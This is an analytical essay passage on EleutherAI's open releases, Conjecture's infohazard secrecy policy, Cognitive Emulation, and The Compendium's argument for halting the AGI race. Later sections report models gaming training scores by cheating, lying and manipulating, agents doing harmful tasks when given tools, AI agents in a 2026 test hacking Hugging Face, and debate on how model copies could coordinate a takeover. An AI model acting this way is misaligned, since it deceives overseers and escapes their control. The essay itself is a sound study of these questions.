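The dataset probably did more for commercial AI than any of the models. Microsoft and Nvidia used it to train Megatron-Turing, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Meta used part of it for OPT-175B, its 2022 copy of GPT-3. CoreWeave wrote that many cutting-edge models had been trained on it, including one from a research institute in Beijing, though CoreWeave was EleutherAI's partner and had an interest in saying so.

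EleutherAI promised not to publish an unprecedentedly large model of its own, but that limit didn't cover other organisations using its data to build one. The 2021 premises don't cover this well either. The GPT-3 paper may have shown everyone that scaling works, but it didn't give them 825 GiB of prepared text. Large companies could have collected their own text, so the Pile probably saved them some weeks of work but didn't determine whether they could build the model.

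The Pile may also have made models better. Black and colleagues reported that GPT-J matched the largest GPT-3 on a test of mathematical problems, although it was about a thirtieth of the size. They attributed this to the scientific and mathematical text in the Pile and recommended the dataset as a way to improve a model's mathematics. This is a contribution to capabilities by any ordinary definition, even though GPT-J was supposed to be too far behind to contribute much. The April version was more cautious and cited Razeghi and colleagues' findings to warn against assuming that the Pile improves a model's reasoning.

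The models themselves mainly helped people who couldn't afford to train one. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 specialised graphics processors for 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks. Anyone with two high-end gaming cards could then run it. GPT-J's developer, Aran Komatsuzaki, told a user quoted by InfoQ that the model needed only a little more than 12 gigabytes of memory. Releasing the models saved the whole cost of training for safety researchers with few resources, as well as for start-ups with products to sell and defence contractors such as Palantir.

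These models probably did not speed up the leading companies much. By the time GPT-NeoX-20B was released, more than a year and a half after GPT-3, those companies had larger models and their own training code. The evidence therefore supports EleutherAI's forecast about its models better than the group's record as a whole, which includes the Pile and the training software.

### Objections from safety researchers

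Some people in the alignment field had doubts about the benefit. Leahy recalled being told to use GPT-2 and challenged to name three experiments he would do with a larger model. He said he could have, but that this missed the point, because researchers should look very hard at these systems before they know what they will find. He thought he had learned most of what he knew by building models himself, which had taught him things he couldn't have learned from papers or OpenAI's service.

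This is a good argument for training a large model, but not necessarily for publishing it. The people who built GPT-NeoX-20B would have gained the same experience if they had kept the weights private. To justify the release, Leahy needed to show that outsiders learned something too, and the interpretability studies are better evidence of that.

Others complained that EleutherAI had sped up the race by drawing attention to scaling. Leahy attributed this complaint to hindsight. He said that researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood the importance of GPT-3 very quickly, and that only the alignment community had not. He also said that of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, four had gone into alignment. That is a benefit if more alignment researchers make AI safer, but it came from the conversations on the server and did not require EleutherAI to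 publish any weights.

EleutherAI had the most trouble with the objection that everyone else could download the models too. Hobbhahn and Räuker's 2022 LessWrong post, *How harmful are improvements in AI*, described a range of attitudes towards speeding up AI. Some people reject any acceleration until researchers know how to make AI safe. Others accept a little as a side effect of safety work. A third group wants safety-minded organisations to control the leading technology so that they can decide who gets access. People at the far end think AI will be good and should come as soon as possible. Hobbhahn and Räuker didn't think any of the first three was clearly best.

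EleutherAI argued for accepting the side effects of releasing models. One member commented on the post that the group's models were far behind the frontier and would add very little to progress towards AGI, while alignment research with a real chance of applying to AGI probably required large language models. The member thought the best outcome would be an alignment technique that worked on a superhuman successor to these models.

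In reply, someone agreed that the models would help safety research, but pointed out that access could also benefit researchers who don't care about alignment. Hobbhahn and Räuker had made a rough count that gives this objection some weight. A search for papers from 2021 found 533 on AI safety and at least 35,000 on machine learning and AI in general. If a release helped every researcher equally, more than 98% of the help would go to people working on something other than safety.

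EleutherAI could answer that researchers at the leading companies already had better models and gained almost nothing from a release, while independent safety researchers had no comparable model. That is reasonable as far as the companies go, but it leaves out the many researchers and start-ups who also had no access and wanted to build more capable systems. It also becomes weaker as open models approach the frontier. The person replying to EleutherAI asked up to what point it makes sense to open closed models for the sake of alignment research, and the 2021 limit applied only to a model thousands of times larger than GPT-3.

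A developer could also have given the weights only to safety researchers. Staged release was already a known alternative, and Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis covered OpenAI's use of it for GPT-2, among other attempts to share AI research more cautiously. The 2021 post doesn't discuss giving researchers private access. EleutherAI had practical reasons to avoid doing so, because it was a volunteer group with no staff to check applications and had promised CoreWeave a public model. It also had a reason of principle, which the April version of *GPT-NeoX-20B* made explicit. Outsiders can't evaluate models independently when a few companies control both the models and the conditions of access, and a list of approved researchers would have made EleutherAI a gatekeeper too.

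## Information hazards and Conjecture's rule of secrecy

When Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture in April 2022, they said the company would keep its results and models private unless it decided to publish them after a review. They called this policy non-disclosure by default. Conjecture was a for-profit company in London, and most of its early staff came from EleutherAI. Its investors included Nat Friedman, who later backed the EleutherAI Institute, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The founders kept a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board.

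Their technical outlook had hardly changed. They accepted the scaling hypothesis, expected AGI soon and planned to train large models of their own, though not ones that would push the frontier. Leahy still argued that some properties worth studying appear only in models close to the state of the art, which had been one of EleutherAI's reasons for building GPT-NeoX-20B. Unlike EleutherAI, Conjecture would mostly restrict access to such models to its own staff.

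### What counted as an infohazard

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (July 2022) distinguishes two of the several meanings of "infohazard". One is information that directly harms the person who hears it. The other is information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. Conjecture was concerned with part of the second kind, information that would speed up the arrival of AGI by increasing the capabilities of companies, teams or people who act without restraint.

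This definition is narrow. Instructions for making a deadly virus could kill many people, but they don't bring AGI any closer, so Conjecture's rules didn't cover them. Someone who opposes an open model because it might help a terrorist isn't worried about an infohazard in this sense either. Conjecture also explicitly excluded information that would only damage its reputation. Without this exclusion, managers could have hidden a failed project by calling it dangerous.

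Conjecture gave five examples of things staff should presume to be infohazards:

1. code that trains neural networks faster
2. a new technique for training them faster
3. a new theory that leads to such techniques
4. the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for faster training
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

Conjecture called the first three obvious. The last two concern methods that are already published, but such methods may go unnoticed until a competent team takes them up, and Conjecture didn't want to draw attention to them.

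None of the five is a trained model. This fits Leahy's comments in adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a LessWrong thread where readers asked the company questions. He still defended EleutherAI's releases, repeating its 2021 argument that the main danger was people knowing that such models could be built. On that view, he could consistently publish GPT-J's weights and forbid a colleague to mention a training trick. It also implies that EleutherAI's open chat was a bigger problem than its models. It doesn't explain why Conjecture kept its own models private by default, for which Leahy needed more general reasons.

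### Leahy's reasons for non-disclosure by default

Leahy explained the rule to LessWrong readers in April 2022, before the company had written its detailed policy. His first reason was that nobody can take back information once it has spread. A group that stays silent by default can still publish later, but publishing by default leaves it with what Leahy called "retroactive damage control". He said he wanted to make sure that staff published on purpose, not to make publishing as hard as possible.

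But secrecy can also do irreversible harm. If a useful alignment result comes out a year late, other researchers have lost that year, and Conjecture thought there were few years left. So the argument for secrecy is strongest for results that help capabilities a lot and alignment only a little.

Leahy also thought that serious alignment work on existing kinds of model would almost certainly turn up ideas for making them more powerful, because poor alignment is one thing that limits their usefulness. If he was right, a laboratory can't avoid producing infohazards just by working on safety.

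His third reason was that EleutherAI had run into difficulties with infohazards, and he saw obvious limits to how well such an open community could contain them. He still thought its members had done an "astoundingly good job" of not pushing every interesting discovery. He understandably gave no examples, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the discoveries were.

In adamShimi's thread, Charlie Steiner asked whether interpretability tools developed now would still work on more general systems that act in the real world, a question central to Conjecture's research plan. Leahy said he expected them to, but that explaining why might be infohazardous, so he would first put the explanation through Conjecture's internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had decided and got no answer in the thread, so readers had to trust Leahy's prediction without seeing his reasons.

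Ethan Perez, another reader, worried that a new organisation with private research would make it harder for alignment researchers to talk to each other. Leahy replied that Conjecture wanted close communication between organisations and was already contacting others. The July policy was partly meant to allow this. Conjecture hoped that two organisations with similar rules could talk more freely, because each would know what the other could repeat and to whom.

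### How the policy worked

Conjecture sorted its work into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What staff need before opening it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | Agreement of every project member and the infohazard coordinator to make it private |
| Private | One or more groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders to make it public |
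| Public | Anyone | Nothing, though staff should still use discretion |

Leahy was the infohazard coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. If he could not do the job, it passed to Alfour, then Black, then Adam Shimi. The coordinator was responsible for settling doubtful cases and for making sure that whoever ran the company knew what it was working on and what it was deliberately avoiding.

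At the start of a project, Leahy and the project's leader chose its secrecy level. They considered what information the project involved, where it was already written down, who knew it and who needed to know it. They usually applied the level to a whole project or code repository rather than to single ideas, because staff would find it easier to keep track of a few large secrets than a hundred small ones. Conjecture accepted that this would also hide some harmless information.

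Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show that the matter was too complicated to accept immediately. A project that might conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as a secret whether or not anyone asked. Anyone who wanted to make an existing public or private project secret had to justify the change, because withdrawing information can draw more attention to it.

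Each secret or private project had an access document that named the people or groups who knew about it and listed anything they could mention more widely. To add a colleague to a secret project, a member first spoke to the project's leader and then gave everyone else in the group a chance to object. If anyone objected, Leahy decided. He could also veto someone all the others wanted, though he was supposed to do so only if he knew something about that person that they didn't.

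Staff were to discuss these projects aloud instead of in writing wherever possible. They could tell colleagues outside the group only that they were working on something secret. If an outsider asked directly, they were to admit that Conjecture had a policy of hiding some things and explain why. Conjecture called this "meta-honesty".

The company was considering four well-known alignment researchers as its trusted outsiders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, but was still asking people whether they would do it. A later copy on the company's website, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), still requires outside approval but leaves out the four names, even though another passage refers readers to the list of trusted sources "above". The public versions don't show whether Conjecture ever had such a panel.

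Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated its secrecy policy. Anyone, including senior managers, who intentionally broke the policy would lose their job immediately. Leahy decided whether a leak was intentional, but he had to be open about the process with everyone who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, Alfour would judge the case, possibly with outside help. The company promised leniency for accidental breaches in the first few months, and wanted staff to report mistakes quickly so that it could improve the rules.

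Conjecture designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies for later, so much of its advice concerned ordinary life. The policy told staff not to brag to romantic partners and reminded them that Google Docs keeps deleted text in a document's history. Most employees were young immigrants who socialized mainly with their colleagues, so a secret project could cut them off from much of their normal conversation. Conjecture thought that lonely or stressed people were more likely to reveal secrets. It considered ensuring that nobody worked only on secret projects, without promising to, and preferred not to employ anyone who had difficulty keeping secrets.

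### Why thirty people can't keep a secret

Conjecture kept secrets even from most of its own staff because, as it put it, "trust does not scale". Suppose that each person has the same probability *p* of keeping all the company's secrets. The probability that 30 people all do so is *p* multiplied by itself 30 times:

- if *p* = 99%, then 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%
- if *p* = 95%, then 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%
- if *p* = 90%, then 0.90³⁰ ≈ 4%

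So even if everyone is 95% reliable, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them will leak something.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the 30 people are independent, meaning that whether one person leaks has no bearing on whether the others do. This is unlikely in a small company, where people share habits, software and worries. If the same things make everyone careful or careless, leaks will tend to occur together, and the chance of no leak will be higher than Conjecture calculated. Without assuming independence, if each person is 99% reliable, the chance of no leak could be anywhere from 70% to 99%. It is 70% if no two people ever leak in the same circumstances, so that their separate 1% risks add up to 30%, and 99% if either everyone leaks or nobody does. If each person is 95% reliable, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

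The calculation also leaves out time, although Conjecture knew that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping everything secret for one year, and the years are also independent, the chance that all 30 people do so for five years is about 22%.

Dividing staff into small groups mainly limits the damage from a leak. Suppose the 30 people form six groups of five, each with its own secret, and everyone is still 95% reliable. Each secret then has a 77% chance of staying safe, and a talkative employee can give away only one of the six. But the chance that all six stay safe is still 21%, because the same 30 people have to keep quiet. Small groups make a leak less likely only if people with fewer secrets are better at keeping them, which Conjecture believed.

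### A faster training method under both sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a researcher studying how a network's internal parts develop notices a change to the training process that seems to halve the computing power needed.

At EleutherAI, she would probably post the idea and her first results in a public channel and recruit others to help test it on a larger model. Members could still decide not to write a paper or release the code, and Leahy thought they were good at this kind of restraint. But anyone reading the server would already know that the method existed and roughly how well it worked.

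At Conjecture, she would speak in private to her project's leader or to Leahy before telling anyone else. They would probably start a separate secret project to test the method, with her and Leahy on the access list. If she then met someone with a similar idea at a conference, she could listen but not discuss it, even if she might never have another chance to talk to that person. Conjecture described almost exactly this situation and called the delay "a feature and not a bug".

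If the method proved useless, she could ask to publish the result, but everyone on the project and most of the trusted outsiders would have to agree. If it worked, Conjecture would normally keep it secret, but could share it with individuals at another alignment organisation, whose coordinator would then also have access. Even if Google published the same method a year later, she could not tell outsiders that Conjecture was using it.

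The value of this secrecy depends on how soon someone else would find the method. If a large company would have found it within six months, Conjecture has delayed its use by six months at most, and independent safety researchers have gone without cheaper experiments for that time. In 2021, EleutherAI thought well-funded organisations would build large models anyway, and someone who thinks the same about training methods will see little point in hiding one. Conjecture expected AGI within a few years, so even a short delay seemed worthwhile.

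### What Conjecture published and whether others followed

Despite its policy, Conjecture published a lot in its first eight months, including interpretability research, essays on why alignment is hard and the policy itself. Its main technical paper proposed studying a network in terms of regions of its internal space, called polytopes, instead of individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A popular post on "simulators" described a language model as something that can imitate many characters without being any one of them.

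In *Conjecture*, a retrospective from that November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) judged that most of the company's work had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They thought they had spent too long polishing it, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They planned to publish faster, including work that was imperfect or "sometimes even stupid", but to continue keeping infohazards secret. The company was therefore moving towards publishing most of its work and hiding a dangerous minority, though outsiders could not know how large that minority was.

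Conjecture also intended other organisations to adopt its policy. Many people and organisations told Conjecture that they supported it, but by November no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar. Leahy and colleagues knew of only one that had done so privately. They added that new state-of-the-art systems were still coming out with no sign of slowing down. Other laboratories had their own restrictions. Anthropic, for example, had a formal review for difficult cases but published less than Conjecture about how it worked.

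Conjecture's secrecy policy had a serious weakness as a way to delay AGI, because a company of about 20 people can withhold its own discoveries but can't slow down other laboratories. Unless they adopted similar rules, Conjecture could at best avoid bringing AGI closer.

### The 2023 critique

In June 2023, two anonymous critics, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, posted *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong under the name Omega. They considered Conjecture's research weak, questioned Leahy's trustworthiness and advised people not to work at the company. Some of their accusations relied on confidential sources, so readers could not check them. One of these was that Leahy had told investors and safety funders different things about the company's priorities.

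Their objections to the infohazard policy are easier to assess, because the policy was public. They called it one of the most restrictive at any AI company and more restrictive than they would recommend. They argued that the policy gave Leahy even more power than the head of a technology company usually has, because only he could see every project. Employees who don't know what their colleagues are building can't tell whether the company is adding to the danger. The critics pointed out that Google had withdrawn from Project Maven, a military AI project, after its employees protested.

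This objection is convincing because Conjecture needed outside approval to publish something, but not to work on it in secret. The policy guarded against careless publication, but not against bad judgement by Leahy about what to build. One commenter thought this didn't matter much, because the head of an AI company has every selfish reason not to destroy the world. That may rule out betrayal, but Leahy could still make an honest mistake.

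The critics also warned that the policy might not last. As far as they knew, Leahy or a majority of the company's owners could overturn it, and Leahy had changed his mind before. He had held back his copy of GPT-2, then released it in November 2019, a week after OpenAI released the original. In a later comment, the critics said he had gone from one extreme at EleutherAI to the other at Conjecture without substantial new evidence.

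They were right that the policy depended on the founders' goodwill, but they exaggerated the reversal. EleutherAI's 2021 argument had already ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size. Leahy also said in April 2022 that Conjecture had been "in the making" for close to a year, so he was planning a private company around the time he was publicly defending the release of GPT-J. This suggests that he wanted different rules for different kinds of work, rather than that he suddenly changed his mind. It also means that no discovery in early 2022 can explain why he set up the company.

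Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and refused to answer it point by point. They complained that it used outdated information and private conversations, and that it presented mistakes Leahy had admitted publicly as signs of low integrity. They also objected to its treatment of EleutherAI's models. Despite their company's commitment to secrecy, they still defended EleutherAI's early releases, writing that the costs and benefits of releasing small open models were a nuanced question, at least "pre-Chinchilla". Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from March 2022, showed that a smaller model trained on more text could beat much larger ones. Conjecture's leaders didn't elaborate, but they may have meant that a small model was no longer necessarily a weak one.

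Conjecture replied that the critics were blaming the wrong people for the race to build more powerful AI. It wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, and that anyone who wanted to stop the race should push for a ban. It did not address the objection that the infohazard policy gave Leahy too much power. The critics responded that their worries about other companies didn't cancel their worries about Conjecture. They said that more than 90% of their post came from public information and their own impressions, but they softened the tone and removed some details.

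Commenters were divided. One thought that merely having an infohazard document put Conjecture "leagues above" OpenAI and Anthropic. Another, who had known some of the founders in EleutherAI's early days and considered Leahy a friend, rejected the attacks on his character but agreed that only a few of the company's posts were as good as expected. This commenter suggested that the reasons might include the restrictive information policies, the troubles of a new company and the difficulty of the research. The critics complained both that Conjecture published too much unfinished work and that it revealed too little about its newer research plan.

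### How Leahy and Black left EleutherAI

Leahy and Black left EleutherAI gradually. When they announced Conjecture in April 2022, Leahy said that the two organisations were separate and neither's policies affected the other. He wrote that EleutherAI was unaffected and would "continue working open source". He and Black would still help moderate and organise EleutherAI and choose its projects, and Conjecture's staff would occasionally contribute. But larger open models were no longer a priority for them, and Black, who had led the work on those models, had much less time for it.

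The infohazard policy gives a blunter reason for starting the company. Conjecture wrote that alignment required coordinated organisations with trustworthy management of information and resources, and that this was "a major reason" for founding it instead of "just supplying EleutherAI with more compute". Conjecture's founders apparently believed that a loose group of volunteers could not do what they now wanted to do, however much compute it had. Gao was among those outside the company who gave feedback on the policy.

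In 2023, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argued that the problems with EleutherAI's loose structure should have been obvious earlier. It said that several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control. It also blamed EleutherAI for helping to create Stability AI, another company with ambitions to build AGI. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had been active on EleutherAI's Discord server and had recruited much of his first team there. Stability AI also employed key EleutherAI staff until the EleutherAI nonprofit could employ them itself.

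In February 2023, Mostaque said that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people working on capabilities at his company and those working on alignment at Conjecture. This account suited Mostaque, who was recruiting from the server, but it left out the people who stayed at EleutherAI. A month later, they announced their own institute, with a head of alignment.

Leahy wrote the farewell in EleutherAI's announcement on behalf of himself and Black, who didn't add a statement of his own. Both were stepping down as organisers and leaders to concentrate fully on Conjecture. Leahy attached no conditions to the handover and didn't ask his successors to adopt his new rules on secrecy. He promised to stay around for "chatting and advice" and invited members to a separate Discord server where Conjecture tested its products in public.

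Leahy did become a director of the new nonprofit. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reported in June 2023 that he and Mostaque both sat on its board. So for at least a short time, Leahy ran one of the most secretive companies in AI safety while helping oversee an institute that did its research in public. EleutherAI's current self-description doesn't name its directors, and it is unclear when Leahy gave up the seat.

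## Why Conjecture's leaders turned from research to prohibition

When Leahy and Black gave up their roles at EleutherAI in March 2023, Conjecture had just changed its research plan. Its leaders had concluded the previous November that most of their first eight months' work had done little for alignment. In February 2023, Leahy and Alfour proposed a different approach, Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), which still aimed to make AI safe by building something. By late 2024, they were arguing that technical research would not be ready in time and that the world had to stop the race to AGI.

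Leahy was already pessimistic before he proposed CoEm. In a December 2022 discussion with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, he said he expected AI's abilities to increase in sudden jumps. If he was right, developers might have no chance to find and fix a problem in one model before the next became dangerous.

### Cognitive Emulation

Leahy and Alfour wanted to build systems whose limits they could state beforehand, whereas most AI companies train a large general network and then test it to find out what it can do. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI safety, describes the goal as "predictably boundable" systems, which Conjecture considered easier to build than a fully aligned AGI and a useful step towards one.

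Conjecture wanted to emulate human reasoning, not the brain's neurons. A chess program built this way would play well for the same reasons that a good human player does, rather than through a method nobody could explain. Leahy and Alfour called the unexplained part of an AI system "magic". Companies usually make their models more capable by adding computing power, which also adds more magic. Conjecture aimed to use as little of it as possible.

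Conjecture's leaders had two reasons to think they could bound such a system. First, people have long experience with human-level reasoning and know roughly what it can achieve and how it goes wrong. Second, if builders deliberately put together the steps behind an ability, they can see which steps produce it and which abilities the system lacks.

Suppose a company wants a system to help design a chemical process. One part of the system looks up known reactions, another proposes a route, and a third checks each step. The builders can inspect what each part passes to the next. If the design works, they can explain why, and they have some grounds for saying the system couldn't run a propaganda campaign.

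But limiting each part doesn't necessarily limit the whole system. A system that takes only human-sized steps may still do things no human could if it takes them a thousand times faster. And if a language model carries out some of the steps, the builders bring back the unexplained computation they were trying to remove. Leahy and Alfour published few technical details because they didn't want to help companies racing to build more powerful AI, so outsiders couldn't judge how well they would deal with these problems.

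CoEm divided people who followed Conjecture's research. One critic thought a small organisation did the most good by producing work others could use, such as Conjecture's earlier interpretability research, and that CoEm would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Someone else replied that nobody knew how to align AI, so a very different proposal that wasn't obviously bad deserved credit.

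The critic had identified a political problem with CoEm. Even if it worked, it would reduce the danger only if the leading companies used it instead of their own methods. They had little reason to switch if it was slower or less powerful, and Conjecture couldn't make them.

### The Compendium

In late 2024, *The Compendium* made the full case for stopping the race. Leahy and Alfour wrote it with Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI. Black was not a co-author. The five wrote it for people with no technical background and promised to keep revising it.

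They announced it on LessWrong and asked anyone who disagreed to say where the argument stopped convincing them. Many readers did. The five authors corrected factual errors and answered some questions about strategy, but left most objections to the argument itself for other readers to debate.

### Developers don't understand what they build

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually find the line that causes a fault. A language model's developers choose the data and the training method, but nobody chooses what each of the billions of parameters does. The phrase "AI is grown, not written" describes this difference. It is a chapter title in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about *The Compendium*. In IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027*, Leahy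 said that engineers can calculate how a bridge will perform before they build it, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

Companies make models more polite by training them on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leahy didn't think this made them safe. In early 2023 he described it as "putting a nice little mask on them with a smiley face".

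Leahy and colleagues added that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence, so people have to judge by what they observe, and they observe AI improving very fast. They wrote that progress was "bottlenecked by resources, not insights", a strong version of the scaling hypothesis. The resources are enormous. One LessWrong reader estimated that a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 specialised chips, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 150 megawatts, as much as 121,000 average American households. *The Compendium* had given a figure of 1,000 households, which Leahy and colleagues promised to check.

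Developers may be able to predict how a model will behave without knowing how it works inside. One reader argued that models trained to avoid bad behaviour also avoid it in new situations. A researcher replied that three recent papers, including one of his own, had found the opposite for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. A chat model might refuse to explain how to do something harmful, but do it when given the tools. The reader pointed out that one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had refused 85% of the time. More capable models also seemed to do better, which suggested that the less capable ones had failed to understand the consequences of their actions.

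That exchange concerned the models of 2024, and more recent evidence is less encouraging. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) argued that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Christiano's criticism carries weight because he helped invent one of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. If he is right, making models more capable won't reliably make them behave better. But researchers found these problems by testing the models, so they can detect at least some bad behaviour.

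### Companies are racing towards superintelligence

Leahy and colleagues blamed the race on well-funded people who believed that AI would give extreme power to whoever built it first. Staff at ControlAI and Conjecture later named this belief the "dominance doctrine". *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) defined it as the prediction that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI would gain overwhelming strategic superiority. This belief could make the race harder to stop. A company that only wants profit may give up a project when regulation makes it expensive, but one that expects the winner to control the future has a reason to continue almost regardless of expense.

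The writer Cal Newport accepts that the companies are reckless but doubts that they will build superintelligence. If he is right, nobody needs to ban it. His *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argued that very large language models are only one part of AI research. He thought the companies could avoid the harm they were causing by making useful products and following ordinary safety rules.

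*The Compendium* dismissed most debate about whether AGI is possible as "rooted in pseudoscience". Without a theory of intelligence, though, it is as hard for Leahy to show that current methods will lead to something far beyond AGI as it is for Newport to show that they will stop short of it. The rapid progress since 2024 supports Leahy's view of how quickly abilities are improving, but doesn't show how far they will go.

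Another reader complained that *The Compendium* had treated Anthropic unfairly by quoting only part of a statement about publication. In the full statement, Anthropic said it usually did not publish research that would speed up AI progress. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began offering it to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

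Anthropic's argument resembles the one behind the limit Leahy had described for EleutherAI's releases. Both arguments have the same weakness, because the limit rises whenever someone else releases a better model.

### Superintelligence could end humanity

Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research. Leahy and colleagues expected that it would then quickly improve itself to superintelligence and beyond, until it was "best described as a god compared to humans". They compared its effect on people with people's effect on other species. Humans drove many animals to extinction without hating them, by reshaping the world for their own purposes.

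This comparison drew some of the strongest criticism. One reader used it to argue the opposite, pointing out that as people became more capable they also created nature reserves and even tried to bring back the mammoth. A sceptic thought the document contained no detailed argument for extinction. The authors acknowledged that several people, mostly technical readers, found this part too thin, and said they were working on it.

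Another critic compared AI to an army. Generals could overthrow most civilian governments by force, but in most countries they rarely try. A reader answered that an American general who ordered a coup would fail because his subordinates would expect everyone else to refuse. Someone else then argued that a billion copies of some future model would also have to coordinate a revolt, and might find it easier to get what they wanted lawfully.

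The reply was that copies of one model would coordinate much better than soldiers, because they would share nearly the same parameters and values. If AI labour also became much cheaper than human labour, AI systems would gain little from trading with people and might do better by taking their land and property. The person who had raised the coordination problem still expected a smoother transition, but agreed that AI would probably end up with most of the world's wealth and power.

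This concession covers much of what Leahy fears. In 2023 he had warned that if people build systems more capable than themselves and don't control them, "then the future belongs to them, not us". But people could lose most of their power without dying out, so a prediction of extinction needs a further argument.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Christiano thought the incident had developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would, but he noted two important differences. The agents didn't see humans as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The attack is evidence that AI agents can escape their operators' control, but it doesn't show that they would want to rule anyone.

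### Alignment will take too long

Leahy and colleagues thought that living safely with such systems would require breakthroughs worthy of Nobel prizes and billions or trillions of dollars. Besides making each program follow instructions, people would have to settle conflicts between their values and prevent disasters caused by many systems acting together. "We suspect that we do not have enough time," they wrote. IBTimes UK reported that Leahy thought the research could take decades and would need philosophers and neuroscientists as well as engineers.

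The argument is that if dangerous AI is *A* years away and alignment will take *L* years, people need to delay dangerous AI by at least *L* − *A* years. If *A* is 5 and *L* is 30, the delay has to be at least 25 years. A six-month pause, like the one Leahy called for in March 2023, would hardly help, except by showing that a longer one was possible. Since nobody knows *L*, no fixed delay is certain to be long enough. This would explain why Leahy later demanded a prohibition lasting until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

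One reader suggested that alignment might take less time if developers made AI follow a constitution, a written set of rules that includes ways to resolve conflicts between values and to change the rules themselves. People would then not have to agree on every moral question first. They might also be able to ask an AI what it expected their actions to lead to. Both ideas could reduce the work, but the AI would have to follow the constitution and answer honestly even when it could get away with not doing so. Christiano concluded that nobody could yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

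He drew a milder political conclusion than Leahy. He thought that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, an AI takeover was about as likely as not. He wanted AI development to slow down now so that governments and companies could set up the security and risk management they would need in order to stop later. Someone can therefore accept most of *The Compendium*'s technical pessimism without calling for a prohibition.

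### Companies won't restrain themselves

*The Compendium* accused the companies of weakening regulation, cutting corners on safety and stirring up conflict between countries to justify their race. It also said they had co-opted much of the work on AI safety. Leahy had reason to doubt that shared concern about extinction would stop the race. In May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too, but their companies went on building more powerful models.

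In the companies' defence, a reader pointed to their scaling policies, which set out, before anyone is hurt, the safeguards a model must have when it reaches a given level of ability. One of *The Compendium*'s authors had answered a similar point by asking "what is the full plan?" A company may detect a dangerous ability in its own model and hold the model back, but its competitors can continue. The author thought that almost everything after detection would require the far-reaching government action proposed in *A Narrow Path*, a separate policy plan that several of the five supported.

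This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks company policies are sufficient. It doesn't show that those policies are useless, since a government that wanted to regulate AI could begin with rules that companies had already tried.

The same reader objected that *The Compendium* counted interpretability among the activities that drive the race, and couldn't see how it would do so. Conjecture had done interpretability research itself. The writers didn't explain the claim in the thread. They may have meant that companies could point to their safety research to win more trust from governments and the public than they should have.

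Companies do sometimes risk losing business to keep a limit. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the US Department of Defense promised not to use its models for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain threat, which would have forced several large companies to cut business ties with it. But Anthropic was only limiting how a customer could use its models, and Leahy thinks no leading company will stop developing more powerful ones on its own.

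### Governments have to stop the race

Leahy and colleagues concluded that humanity must oppose the AI race and build global governance that could develop AI responsibly. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason opposed state control, arguing that a moratorium would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage and that governments themselves might use AI to spy on people or kill them. It called for developers to train AI to respect liberty instead.

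The argument about rivals is strong against a halt by one country but weaker against an agreement that binds all countries, which is what *The Compendium* called for. The danger of government abuse remains, because an authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would be very powerful. Training AI to respect liberty doesn't avoid this problem, since it requires reliable control over a model's values, which Leahy says nobody has.

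A harder problem was that Conjecture's leaders were relying on governments to end a race they expected those governments to join. They had written that the companies would soon have the support of nations. Their answer was public pressure. If enough people understood the danger, politicians would have a reason to act.

Readers doubted this would work. One said that fewer than a dozen people attended the protests of PauseAI, another campaign group, and that a hostile reader might see the proposals as a manifesto for world domination. Another thought it strange to describe the most important problem in the world and then tell people to "post on Twitter and talk to your friends", and questioned whether someone should leave a respected safety research group to do that.

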